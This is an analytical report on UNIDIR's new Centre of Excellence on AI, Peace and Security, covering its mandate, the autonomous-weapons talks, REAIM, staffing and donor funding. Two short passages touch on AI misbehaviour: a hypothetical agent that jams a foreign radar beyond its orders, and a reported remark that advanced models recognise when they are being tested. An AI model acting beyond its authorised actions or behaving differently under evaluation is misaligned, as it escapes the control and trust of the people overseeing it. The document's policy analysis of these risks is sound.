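# UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security: mandate, structure and planned work

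## What is UNIDIR, and where do states discuss military AI?

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva studies disarmament and international security. It is an autonomous institute within the UN, and most of its money comes from voluntary contributions by governments. In June 2026 it launched the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security (the Centre), a platform for its research, dialogue and training on AI, according to UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence* page.

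The Centre works on military AI, meaning AI used for any military purpose, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and command. Governments have discussed parts of this subject since long before the Centre existed, in several forums that differ in who may attend and what each can adopt.

### An institute that studies and advises

UNIDIR's origins go back to the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament in 1978. In December 1979 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to establish the institute, a request it recalled in *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024). According to the United Nations, UNIDIR started in Geneva in 1980 within the UN Institute for Training and Research, and the Assembly made it autonomous in 1982. Its statute followed in 1984. The UN's entry for the resolution, *United Nations Institute for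 Disarmament Research* (1984), lists the vote on 17 December as 141 in favour, 1 against and 3 abstentions. The statute took effect on 1 January 1985.

UNIDIR's statute gives it four tasks: supplying states with fuller data on international security and armaments, helping all states take part in disarmament on an informed basis, assisting negotiations through "objective and factual studies and analyses", and carrying out longer-term research that might prompt new negotiations. UNIDIR cannot adopt rules and does not negotiate them, and governments are free to ignore its advice.

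Besides writing reports, UNIDIR facilitates diplomatic dialogues, brings governments together with other groups, and develops tools meant to build transparency and confidence between states.

The Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, a group of outside experts, also serves as UNIDIR's Board of Trustees. The Secretary-General chooses its members for two-year terms. According to UNIDIR, the Board oversees the institute's activities and operations, including its finances. Robin Geiss, a German international lawyer, has been UNIDIR's director since 2021. The director reports to the General Assembly every year on past activities and on future plans and budgets. The Board endorsed one of these reports, UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2025), at a session in New York on 24 June 2025. The Assembly's First Committee, which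 deals with disarmament and international security, also formally considers the institute every five years, according to a background paper by UNIDIR (2020). States can therefore question UNIDIR's work regularly, while its autonomy is meant to protect the independence of its research.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Military AI includes software that doesn't control weapons. An army might, for example, use AI to read thousands of intelligence reports and put the most urgent at the top of an analyst's list. A person decides what to do with the list, but if the software ranks a false report first, a commander may act on a wrong picture of the enemy. Several of the dangers that UNIDIR associates with military AI, such as misperception, bias and unintended escalation, can arise in this way even when no autonomous weapon is involved.

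The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. One example is a munition that circles over an area, compares what its sensors detect with a stored target profile, and dives on whatever matches. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC warns that the people who use an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where.

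Diplomats have worked out a more technical description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The draft before the intergovernmental expert group in December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a system as an integrated combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. The version that the group adopted in September 2026 excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target and the timing. This appears to leave out software that proposes targets to an officer, who then picks one and sets the time, even if the officer accepts nearly every proposal. Such software is still military AI, so states that want to discuss it need another forum.

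### The expert group on autonomous weapons

The longest-running of these discussions takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with 128 states parties. The parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. In 1995 they adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them, and by May 2026 it had 111 parties. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The parties decide by consensus, which Løvold describes as giving a de facto veto to any state intent on blocking progress.

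Autonomous weapons came onto the agenda in 2013, when the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. Three such meetings took place between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Convention's Fifth Review Conference then created a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts. The group is "open-ended", which in UN usage means that every party may attend. The parties have since renewed its mandate, and the group worked under the mandate of November 2023 for the next three years, according to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025).

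Under that cautious mandate, the group had to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the process to a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 and worked from a draft that the chair revised as positions changed. Observer states, the UN, the ICRC, civil society groups and academics contributed, but only the parties could adopt the result. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that they did so on 4 September 2026, after negotiations that ran into the night.

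The agreed elements confirm that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons. Under them, states should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and people remain responsible for their use. States should also set suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and keep the ability to switch a weapon off where feasible. They should guard against automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output too readily. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), gives the fullest account of these elements and of the conference that followed.

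The elements do not include a list of banned weapons. The ICRC wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. It complained that the second prohibition was left out of the final text despite wide support. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Russia was content with the report. It saw no convincing case for further restrictions because, in its view, existing law already covers these weapons and each state should choose its own methods of human control. States in the talks have disagreed for years over whether existing law needs only to be applied or leaves gaps that only new prohibitions can close.

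### The review conference of November 2026

The group's mandate ended with its report, so the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, had to decide what came next. The conference had several proposals to consider.

| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
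| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft to the parties in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair-designate of the committee on new protocols | A new protocol | Draft to the parties in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report to the parties in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states answered that the group had talked enough and should settle the remaining points by negotiation. Around 100 countries favoured binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed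 them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

The conference, which ended on 21 November, endorsed the elements and gave the expert group a new two-year mandate to draw up an instrument, again by consensus and without prejudging its nature. The group must recommend in its report what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told AFP that some countries objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate and that the parties settled on "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

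The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots saw it as the lowest common denominator. Both views have some support in the text. The 2023 mandate only let the group collect elements of an instrument, whereas the new one requires it to write the instrument itself, in two years instead of three. But the hardest question, whether the result will bind anyone, has been postponed to 2028, when the same consensus rule will apply. The conference set a discouraging precedent, since the parties failed to adopt even an agenda or rules of procedure, as 日本時事新聞 reported from the final document. Reuters attributed the cancellation of some formal meetings to Russian objections over those rules.

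The group's next sessions are from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so even complete success in 2028 would not address other military uses of AI.

### The REAIM summits

Governments first took up that wider subject outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024, and Spain the third, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Participants include government representatives, international organisations, academics, civil society groups and companies. Including companies makes sense because suppliers make many of the decisions about data, design and testing that determine how a military system behaves. Between summits, regional consultations in 2024 and 2025 gave more governments a chance to contribute. Kenya hosted those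 for Africa.

A REAIM summit can issue an outcome document, but it is not based on a treaty and cannot create legal obligations. The document from A Coruña prioritized putting principles of responsible AI into practice (UNIDIR, 2026). For an army, that means deciding, for example, what evidence of reliability to demand before it buys a system and how to respond when one fails.

The series has no mandate that expires, and each summit has depended on a state willing to host it. Its future was an open question in A Coruña, where Geiss, whose institute had advised all three host governments, told the plenary that REAIM was at an inflection point. UNIDIR's explanation was that UN processes on the same subject were growing, so governments would have to keep the various efforts coherent and watch how they spent limited resources.

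### The General Assembly and the informal exchanges

Those UN processes start from General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which widened the UN's discussion from autonomous weapons to all military AI, including software that ranks intelligence reports. The change also brought in more states, because all 193 UN members sit in the Assembly and dozens of them have not joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

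The Assembly's First Committee debates disarmament each autumn and sends draft resolutions to the full Assembly. Both can decide by majority vote, so no single state can block a text. This allowed 163 states to call in October 2026 for negotiations on autonomous weapons, over the objections of five. Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, however, whereas the Convention can produce binding law if no party objects.

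Resolution 79/239 was followed by a report by the Secretary-General on AI in the military domain and, in the Assembly's next session, by resolution 80/58. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) treats the three together as a shift towards implementation and practical measures. Resolution 80/58 led to a round of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, which were for discussion rather than for negotiating or adopting rules. Unlike the expert group, which had sessions scheduled into 2027, the exchanges had no further rounds scheduled, and any continuation was for the Assembly to decide.

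UNIDIR scheduled its conference on AI, security and ethics for 18 and 19 June, directly after the exchanges, when diplomats who followed the subject were already in the city. It launched the Centre the day before the conference opened.

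## What is the Centre set up to do?

### A launch in June, another in October

UNIDIR presented the Centre twice on 17 June 2026 at the Palais des Nations, the UN's main building in Geneva. In the morning, UNIDIR (2026) held a "pre-launch" briefing with Switzerland and Pakistan and asked governments and others whether they wanted to support or join the work. UNIDIR (2026) then formally launched the Centre at an evening reception, to which it invited diplomatic missions, UN agencies and Geneva institutions that deal with AI and security. UNIDIR (2026) also treated June as the launch date in November, when it advertised an event on the Centre's progress six months after its launch.

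UNIDIR publicised the Centre again in October, while the First Committee was in session in New York. It planned a series of events there, including a presentation of the Centre (UNIDIR, 2026). On 20 October Geiss told reporters at UN headquarters that the Centre would launch its Forum two days later. The Forum is the Centre's consultative body, open to governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society.

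ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, presented the Forum as a new UN initiative and the first international forum where the key players could tackle the issue. The story mentions that UNIDIR had set up the Centre in the summer, but someone who read only the headline could think the Centre itself was created in October. "First" is also an overstatement, because the REAIM summits have brought governments and companies together on military AI since 2023. In Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026), a UN News report, Geiss made the narrower claim that the Forum would be the first and only one of its kind within the UN system.

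The two reports also differ on the Forum's tasks. UN News listed three: responsible behaviour by industry, a shared vocabulary for AI security, and the misuse of AI by armed groups. The Associated Press described the work on industry and on armed groups as separate initiatives of the Centre, and in its report Geiss was vague about what the Forum would do.

Both stories appeared before the launch date. A few days after it, Daryo's *UN Institute Launches Platform for AI and International Security Discussions*, a short summary of an article from the Kazakh outlet Ratel.kz, reported that UNIDIR had launched the platform. The launch probably went ahead, but the evidence is weak. The summary gives no launch date and names no participants, and Daryo warns that its translated items are machine-generated and may contain errors.

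### The mandate and who gave it

UNIDIR calls the Centre its "global, permanent platform dedicated to advancing AI governance in the peace and security domain". It explained this on the day of the launch in *A new home for AI governance* (2026), an interview with Geiss and Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads its Security and Technology Programme. The Centre is the umbrella for all of UNIDIR's work on AI and security, so much of what it offers already existed, including a yearly conference, a roundtable of experts and an online collection of national AI policies.

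UNIDIR does not mention in any of these announcements a General Assembly resolution or a decision by its Board of Trustees that created the Centre. Geiss described the launch as part of the institute's own evolution. The Board held its two 2026 sessions in January and from 24 to 26 June (United Nations, 2026). The second session came a week after the launch, so any earlier approval at a Board session would have been in January or before. The director's report to the General Assembly in July 2026 covers only 2025.

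The Centre seems to rest on UNIDIR's general powers under its statute, which already include research and help for states that take part in disarmament talks. UNIDIR does not need a vote of 193 governments to reorganise its own programmes. But without such a vote, states have not agreed on the Centre's aims or promised to attend its meetings. UNIDIR intends the Centre to be "permanent", though a later director could reorganise the work again.

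### Knowledge, dialogue and action

UNIDIR divides the Centre's work into three lines. "Knowledge" covers research and foresight: following new technology, finding gaps in existing policy and collecting good practice. "Dialogue" means meetings where governments, companies, academics and civil society groups can talk between major summits and UN sessions. Under "action", the Centre offers training, practical guidance and toolkits.

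A defence ministry writing its first policy on military AI could use the Centre's research, meetings and training. The Centre's researchers could show its officials what other countries' policies contain and which risks they miss. At a meeting, the officials could ask a supplier what test results it can share, and ask military lawyers from other countries what evidence they demand before approving a system. Training and a written guide could then help the officials turn the answers into rules for their own army. The ministry would be responsible for adopting and enforcing those rules.

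Persi Paoli named some early priorities for each line. Research will cover agentic AI, links between AI and fields such as cyber and biological security, and the spread of AI capabilities. The Centre wants more contact with industry in particular. Its practical products are to include guidance for national strategies and a lexicon of AI security terms.

### Three subject areas

The Centre's first subject area is AI in the military domain, which covers command and control, autonomous weapons, how people and machines work together, and compliance with international law. Agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision, shows why the area extends beyond weapons. Suppose officers tell an AI agent to protect a convoy, and the agent chooses to jam a radar across the border. The radar's owners may mistake the jamming for the start of an attack, and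 the officers may not yet know it has happened. UNIDIR's *From intelligence to agency* (2025), the programme of an event on such systems, warned that agentic AI worsens the risks to human oversight, accountability and legal compliance, particularly when actions escalate or when it is hard to tell who is behind them.

The second area, AI and global security, covers peace operations, crisis management, cyber operations, disinformation, weapons of mass destruction and efforts to stop their spread. The users of AI here may be armed groups rather than armies. Geiss told reporters in October that such groups already use AI to plan and carry out operations and to organise their logistics. Customs officers who can stop a shipment of rifles at a border cannot stop a group from downloading an AI model or paying for a subscription. Diplomats discussing the spread of AI mostly worried about armed groups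 obtaining autonomous weapons, and UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence proliferation* (2025) argued that the wider problem remained underexplored. The area also includes crisis management between major powers. In September 2026, as Global Issues reported, the United States proposed a mechanism for it and China to warn each other of AI incidents that might threaten national security.

The third area covers governance questions common to the other two, such as testing, technical standards, transparency, data, human rights and dual use (the civilian and military use of the same technology). For example, a company might train software to recognise vehicles for a civilian mapping service and later sell it to an army. If nearly all the training pictures show lorries in daylight, the software may mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle at night. An officer relying on it can't know this unless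 someone has tested for it and shared the result. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a voluntary guideline for companies, is the institute's main attempt to influence how suppliers handle such problems.

Persi Paoli sees a particular opportunity for the Centre in this third area. People who work on civilian AI have developed many of the most advanced practices in testing, risk management and accountability, but they rarely meet people who work on arms control. The Centre is meant to pass these practices on to the arms control community. It is uncertain how well they would suit military AI, because an army may refuse to publish test results that a bank or hospital would have to disclose, and an enemy will try to make a military system fail.

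### What the Centre cannot do

Like UNIDIR itself, the Centre cannot negotiate or adopt rules. Its mission, as UNIDIR describes it, also includes no power to inspect. If an army ignored the Centre's advice on testing an AI system and the system then hit an ambulance, the Centre would have no right to enter the base, read the system's logs or punish anyone.

At the launch, Geiss asked for better coordination, stronger capacity and more informed dialogue, and said that the goal was "not a single, unified framework". He went further on autonomous weapons at the October press conference, where he called for a legally binding treaty, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BM'den askeri yapay zekanın düzenlenmesi için bağlayıcı anlaşma yapılması çağrısı*. The UN Secretary-General has repeatedly called for one too.

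UNIDIR's director wants a treaty, which is in tension with the institute's description of the Centre as a neutral forum for the debate. Diplomats from states that oppose binding rules could fairly ask whether UNIDIR can lead an even-handed discussion of whether a treaty is needed. UNIDIR could answer that its director may hold a view as long as opponents of a treaty get an equal hearing and its research presents their arguments accurately. Governments can judge whether it meets those conditions from the Centre's meetings and publications.

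### The argument for a permanent platform

UNIDIR's case for the Centre begins with the claim that AI governance is fragmented. Geiss says that separate communities are discussing AI in arms control, human rights, development and digital policy at the same time, with little contact between them, so policymakers have to act without a full picture. He does not blame a lack of effort. UNIDIR adds that no single forum covers AI's security implications comprehensively and continuously.

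Experts outside the institute share the worry. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, wrote in October 2025 that overlapping activities in different forums could entrench divisions between groups with different priorities and make common governance harder to reach. HCSS is not entirely independent of the institute, because it runs the secretariat of a commission on military AI for which Persi Paoli served as an expert. It also sees some benefit in having several forums if they coordinate, since one can set technical standards while another handles political negotiation.

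Better coordination won't remove all of the fragmentation, because some of it comes from governments choosing forums where they can get the result they want or block the one they fear. Some states still resist a treaty on autonomous weapons after hearing the case for one in Geneva for more than ten years. A platform that connects communities can help officials find useful work they have missed in a neighbouring field, but it can do much less to resolve disagreements between governments that already understand each other's positions.

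The next premise is that the existing processes are time-limited. This is largely correct for military AI, since none of the forums, from the expert group to the REAIM summits, has a guaranteed future. When a process stops, its participants move to other posts, and those who join the next one have to rebuild contacts and knowledge. UNIDIR wants the Centre to maintain both between processes.

States have agreed on a permanent UN forum for cyber security, the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as open, inclusive and led by states. They have not yet agreed on a permanent forum for military AI, and UNIDIR cannot make that decision for them. If a negotiating group's mandate lapses, the Centre can go on holding seminars and publishing research, but it cannot continue the negotiation.

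UNIDIR's remaining premise is that many governments lack the people and expertise to take part. Geiss told the October press conference that a few countries and companies shape the security consequences of military AI, which affect every other state. A ministry with nobody who understands machine learning will struggle to judge a supplier's promises or propose wording in a negotiation. At the informal exchanges in June, Irma Argüello of the Argentine foundation NPSGlobal argued that training and institutions are also a practical way to reduce danger, even between states that distrust each other, because they make governments more transparent and predictable (Argüello, 2026, *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*).

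Training is probably the strongest part of UNIDIR's case, since it does not require rivals to agree on anything first. It also suits a lasting institution, because officials change jobs and their successors need training. But it will probably have little effect on the most powerful armed forces, which have their own experts. Better-informed officials elsewhere also cannot make them change what they build.

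Someone who accepts all three premises might still ask why UNIDIR needs a new centre, since its Security and Technology Programme was already doing research, holding meetings and advising governments. Persi Paoli answers that a single framework lets the institute do more as demand grows. A single point of contact may also help diplomats who are new to the subject. These are reasonable grounds for consolidating the work, but they justify the Centre only if it does more than UNIDIR's separate projects would have done without it.

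### Does the Centre duplicate other bodies?

The Centre exists to reduce fragmentation, so it has to show that it doesn't add to it. UNIDIR says it designed the Centre to "complement — not duplicate" existing initiatives by providing continuity, linking military and civilian discussions, making it easier for developing countries to take part, and moving from principles to practice. Four bodies do similar enough work that comparing the Centre with them can test this claim.

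The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325. The panel assesses scientific evidence, and the Dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss policy. The resolution was also the starting point for *Shaping AI for Impact*, an event by UNICC, the UN's computing centre. The Global Commission on REAIM was a group of experts that grew out of the REAIM summits. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is a research laboratory at the University of Cape Town.

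| Body | Subject | Who takes part | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Centre | Military AI, AI and global security, and related governance questions | UNIDIR staff, with a Forum open to governments, companies, academics and others | Permanent, in UNIDIR's description |
| Scientific Panel | Evidence on the risks, benefits and effects of AI outside the military domain | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | Three-year terms |
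| Global Dialogue | Governance of AI outside the military domain | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | First meeting in July 2026, next in May 2027 |
| Global Commission on REAIM | Military AI | Commissioners and experts from several disciplines | 18 months of work before its report of September 2025 |
| African Hub | AI safety and AI security in Africa | Researchers in Cape Town and their partners | Launched in November 2025 |

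The Global Commission's work is closest to the Centre's military work. Its report, *Responsible by Design*, makes recommendations to states, armed forces and industry on the whole life of an AI system, and proposes a way to give global governance a lasting institutional form. The Centre would complement this by helping governments apply the recommendations, but would duplicate it if it spent its first years writing another general set. Persi Paoli's part in both the commission and the Centre makes it easier to help governments in this way. UNIDIR's claim of continuity is convincing here because the commission has delivered its main product and the Centre has no end date.

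Resolution 79/325 keeps both UN bodies, the panel and the Dialogue, out of the military domain, but in practice their discussions overlap with the Centre's work. At the Dialogue's first meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke about civilian AI chips moving to the battlefield, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), a UN News report. The panel had warned in June that AI could cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the Dialogue that advanced models can recognise when they are being tested. Malicious use is part of the Centre's work on global security, and a model that behaves differently when tested is a problem for any army that wants to buy it.

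The overlap is therefore in dual-use technology, misuse and testing. There the Centre could save effort by starting from the panel's findings and asking what they mean for armed forces. Of the three, only the Centre covers command and control, targeting and the law of armed conflict.

The African Hub's name is the most similar to the Centre's, but its work is rather different. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) gives the hub's two concerns as making AI systems reliable and defending them against deliberate attack. The hub aims to prevent harm to individuals and groups of consumers, and to give African researchers more influence in a debate that others have dominated. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry support it. Its stated programme does not cover armed forces, so its research overlaps little with the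 Centre's.

Training is more delicate because UNIDIR promises to lower the barriers for developing countries from Geneva, while the hub's founders want Africans to define the risks and remedies themselves. A course on military AI for African officials would be more useful if the two organisations planned it together, and the hub could contribute local knowledge that UNIDIR's staff may lack. If Geneva and Cape Town sent separate invitations, the two would be competing for the time of the same few officials.

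## Who runs the Centre, who pays for it and which states back it?

UNIDIR runs the Centre itself. Its director sets the direction and raises the money, and the institute's Security and Technology Programme does the daily work. Outsiders can advise through an expert advisory council and the Forum.

### The people in charge

Robin Geiss specialises in the law of armed conflict. He taught at the University of Glasgow and was a legal adviser at the ICRC before he joined UNIDIR. By mid-November 2026 UNIDIR listed eight people besides him on the Centre's team: an acting programme head, four researchers, a research assistant, a fellow and a graduate professional. They may not all work on the Centre full time, and one researcher, Shimona Mohan, also belongs to a second UNIDIR programme.

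Giacomo Persi Paoli was head of the programme on 17 June, when he explained the Centre's priorities in UNIDIR's launch interview. By November the deputy head, Francesca Bosco, was acting head. UNIDIR does not explain the change on the Centre's page, so Persi Paoli may have left the institute or Bosco may only be filling in temporarily. The change could slow the Centre down a little, because Persi Paoli had useful contacts from his work for the Global Commission on REAIM and an acting head may hesitate to start multi-year projects.

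Security and Technology was already UNIDIR's largest programme. In 2025 it had 20.5 of the institute's 77 full-time positions, according to UNIDIR's annual report to the General Assembly. To save money, UNIDIR created no further positions that year, and it budgeted only about $200,000 more for staff in 2026. The Centre therefore probably began mostly with people who already worked on AI at the institute.

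The Centre may struggle to keep its researchers. UNIDIR hires them as contractors through the UN Office for Project Services and reserves UN staff contracts for programme heads, their deputies and core institutional posts. It sets the contractors' pay in dollars, which have been buying less in Geneva. UNIDIR raised this pay slightly each year from 2023 to 2025 but had budgeted no increase for 2026, and it acknowledges that it is hard to keep its best people. Losing them could make it harder for the Centre to preserve contacts and knowledge between diplomatic processes, as it is supposed to do.

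### Who advises and who decides

On the Centre's page, UNIDIR does not name the members of the advisory council or explain who chooses them, how long they serve or whether they must declare their financial interests. The council's advice will depend on who sits on it. For example, engineers from arms companies and lawyers from humanitarian organisations would probably suggest very different changes to the same draft on targeting software.

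UNIDIR already has some experience with this problem from running RAISE, a standing roundtable of experts from governments, companies, academia and civil society. It publishes a list of RAISE members, including an engineer from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, but some members have chosen to keep their names off it, according to UNIDIR's *RAISE* page. Staying off the list may let an expert whose employer works for an army speak more freely. If UNIDIR allowed the same on the advisory council, however, readers of the Centre's reports could not tell whose advice had shaped them.

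The council's name resembles that of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, whose members also act as UNIDIR's Board of Trustees, but the two have very different powers. The Board approves the institute's programme of work each year and receives financial updates twice a year, so it can hold Geiss to account, although his post also makes him a member. UNIDIR does not describe the advisory council as having comparable authority over the Centre. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists among the Board's members Thompson Chengeta, a Zimbabwean professor who works on law and AI, and Anton Khlopkov, who directs a security think tank in Moscow.

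On the Centre's page, UNIDIR asks only that Forum participants be "committed to engaging on key issues" in the field, and mentions no fee, selection procedure or voting rule. At a briefing on the morning of the launch, it set aside five minutes to explain the governance structure and how to take part in the Forum. In November it was still publicising opportunities to engage with the Centre.

"Consultative" presumably means that the Forum's participants can make proposals but cannot give UNIDIR instructions. If every company and government in the Forum asked the Centre to study AI in nuclear command, UNIDIR could still decline for lack of money and staff. Cautious governments can join easily because they commit to nothing. But participants have little reason to spend much time on the Forum unless they see UNIDIR using their ideas, and UNIDIR has not promised on the Centre's page to publish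 their advice or respond to it.

### How UNIDIR pays for its work

UNIDIR collected $12 million from 44 donors in 2025, according to its *Funding and support* page. Interest and other income brought its total revenue to $12.7 million, down from $14.3 million in 2024. UNIDIR spent $13.6 million in 2025 and covered the difference with money from earlier years.

UNIDIR reported in its review of the year that voluntary contributions made up 93 per cent of its funding. Nearly all the rest was a grant of about $786,000 from the UN's regular budget, to which all member states must contribute. UNIDIR uses the grant mainly to pay its director and executive officer, and also for quarterly briefings to the UN's regional groups and three events a year in countries outside the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states. The salaries of the Centre's programme head and researchers therefore depend on voluntary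 contributions.

Even the regular grant is uncertain. The UN has cut many budgets by 20 per cent, and UNIDIR was asking for an exemption in 2026. A cut of that size would reduce the grant to about $629,000, less than the two salaries cost in 2025. In December 2024, before the UN's funding crisis, an assessment recommended that the regular budget also pay for a deputy director, three programme heads and a head of communications. UNIDIR is keeping the deputy director's post vacant to save money.

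The conditions that donors attach to their money affect the Centre at least as much as the total. UNIDIR distinguishes three kinds of contribution:

| Kind of contribution | Share of donor revenue in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly earmarked | 59% | 44% |
| Softly earmarked for a programme | 36% | 49% |
| Unearmarked | 5% | 7% |

UNIDIR must spend a tightly earmarked grant on the project the donor specifies, such as a study of how armies test AI that sorts intelligence reports. A softly earmarked grant to the Security and Technology Programme could pay for that study or for a course for diplomats, depending on the programme's needs. UNIDIR can spend unearmarked money, which came to about $910,000 in 2025, on any part of its work, including subjects far from AI such as the reintegration of former fighters. The General Assembly has asked donors for multi-year funding that is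 unearmarked or softly earmarked, and UNIDIR repeats the appeal on its funding page.

Eight donors pay for most of the institute, having supplied about three-quarters of its voluntary contributions before refunds in 2025. The European Union gave $2.03 million and Germany $1.97 million, together about 35 per cent of those contributions. Switzerland, Norway and Italy each gave between $900,000 and $1 million, and Canada, Spain and the Netherlands each gave more than $500,000. Among the smallest contributions were $626 from Sri Lanka and $620 from Cameroon.

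UNIDIR received $8.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, including $3.2 million from the European Union. A new donor, the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva, gave the second-largest sum, $1.2 million. UNIDIR's accounts do not show what the foundation's money was for, so they do not establish a link to the Geneva-based Centre, which launched a few months later.

UNIDIR also doesn't mention the Centre in the report's plans for 2026 and 2027, although the UN issued the report on 21 July, five weeks after the launch. The report contains budgets only for the whole institute, so readers can't work out from them what the Centre costs. The 2026 budgets were $12.6 million in a cautious version and $16.9 million in an ambitious one, and UNIDIR uses the higher figure when it appeals for funds.

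The forecast for 2027 is a better guide to the Centre's prospects. UNIDIR expects revenue of $10.2 million and spending of $14.4 million. It could cover the $4.2 million gap from its balance, which would fall from $10.6 million to $6.4 million. The forecast is deliberately conservative, and new grants may well improve it. But if donors gave this little for two years in a row, UNIDIR would have to cut its work or spend nearly all of its balance, so the Centre's permanence depends on donors continuing to renew their support.

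### Money from the five nuclear powers

Geiss said at his October 2026 press conference that the Centre had received funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News. The story gives no amounts. UNIDIR's annual report supports a somewhat different claim, that all five funded the institute as a whole in 2025, for the fourth year in a row.

| Donor to UNIDIR | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
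|---|---|---|
| Britain | $388,085 | $191,436 |
| France | $201,266 | None recorded |
| United States | $149,589 | $100,000 |
| Russia | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| China | $20,000 | None recorded |

The five contributions in 2025 add up to about $859,000, less than Switzerland alone gave. UNIDIR also refunded $299,830 to the United States that year, twice what it received from the country, and does not explain the refund in the report.

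These figures end in March 2026, before UNIDIR launched the Centre, so they would not show any later gifts to it. UNIDIR expected more money from France during the year. Still, Geiss was probably describing the institute's donors, because UNIDIR has used almost the same words about its general funding for years. A government that gives unearmarked money to UNIDIR may pay for some of the Centre's work without having decided to support it. Until UNIDIR publishes a list of grants to the Centre, it is safest to say only that all five nuclear powers fund the institute that runs it.

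These contributions are small compared with the institute's costs. UNIDIR's three events outside the OECD cost about $14,000 each in 2025, so China's contribution would have covered one of them with some money left over. The contributions matter more politically, because Russia, the United States and China can hardly dismiss UNIDIR as a rival's project when all three help fund it. But contributing does not commit a government to take the Centre's advice, or even to send an official to the Forum.

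### Switzerland, Pakistan and the founding partners

Switzerland has been the Centre's most visible backer. Reto Wollenmann, who advises the Swiss foreign ministry on AI and international security, spoke at the morning briefing about what the Centre could contribute. UNIDIR (2026) announced in its invitation to the evening reception that Alexandre Fasel, a Swiss state secretary, would speak there. Switzerland was also UNIDIR's third-largest donor in 2025, with about $953,000. It has an interest in the Centre's success because Geneva competes with other cities to host international organisations and the talks that come with them.

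Pakistan has supported the Centre publicly but gave UNIDIR only $5,000 in 2025 and nothing in the first quarter of 2026. It co-hosted the briefing, where Husham Ahmed, a counsellor at its mission in Geneva, spoke alongside Wollenmann, according to UNIDIR's programme. Pakistan is a developing country with nuclear weapons and is not part of the Western group that supplies most of UNIDIR's money. Its support is useful to the Centre, which wants to make it easier for developing countries to take part in the debate. Co-hosting the briefing does not mean that Pakistan helps to run the Centre or has agreed to follow its guidance.

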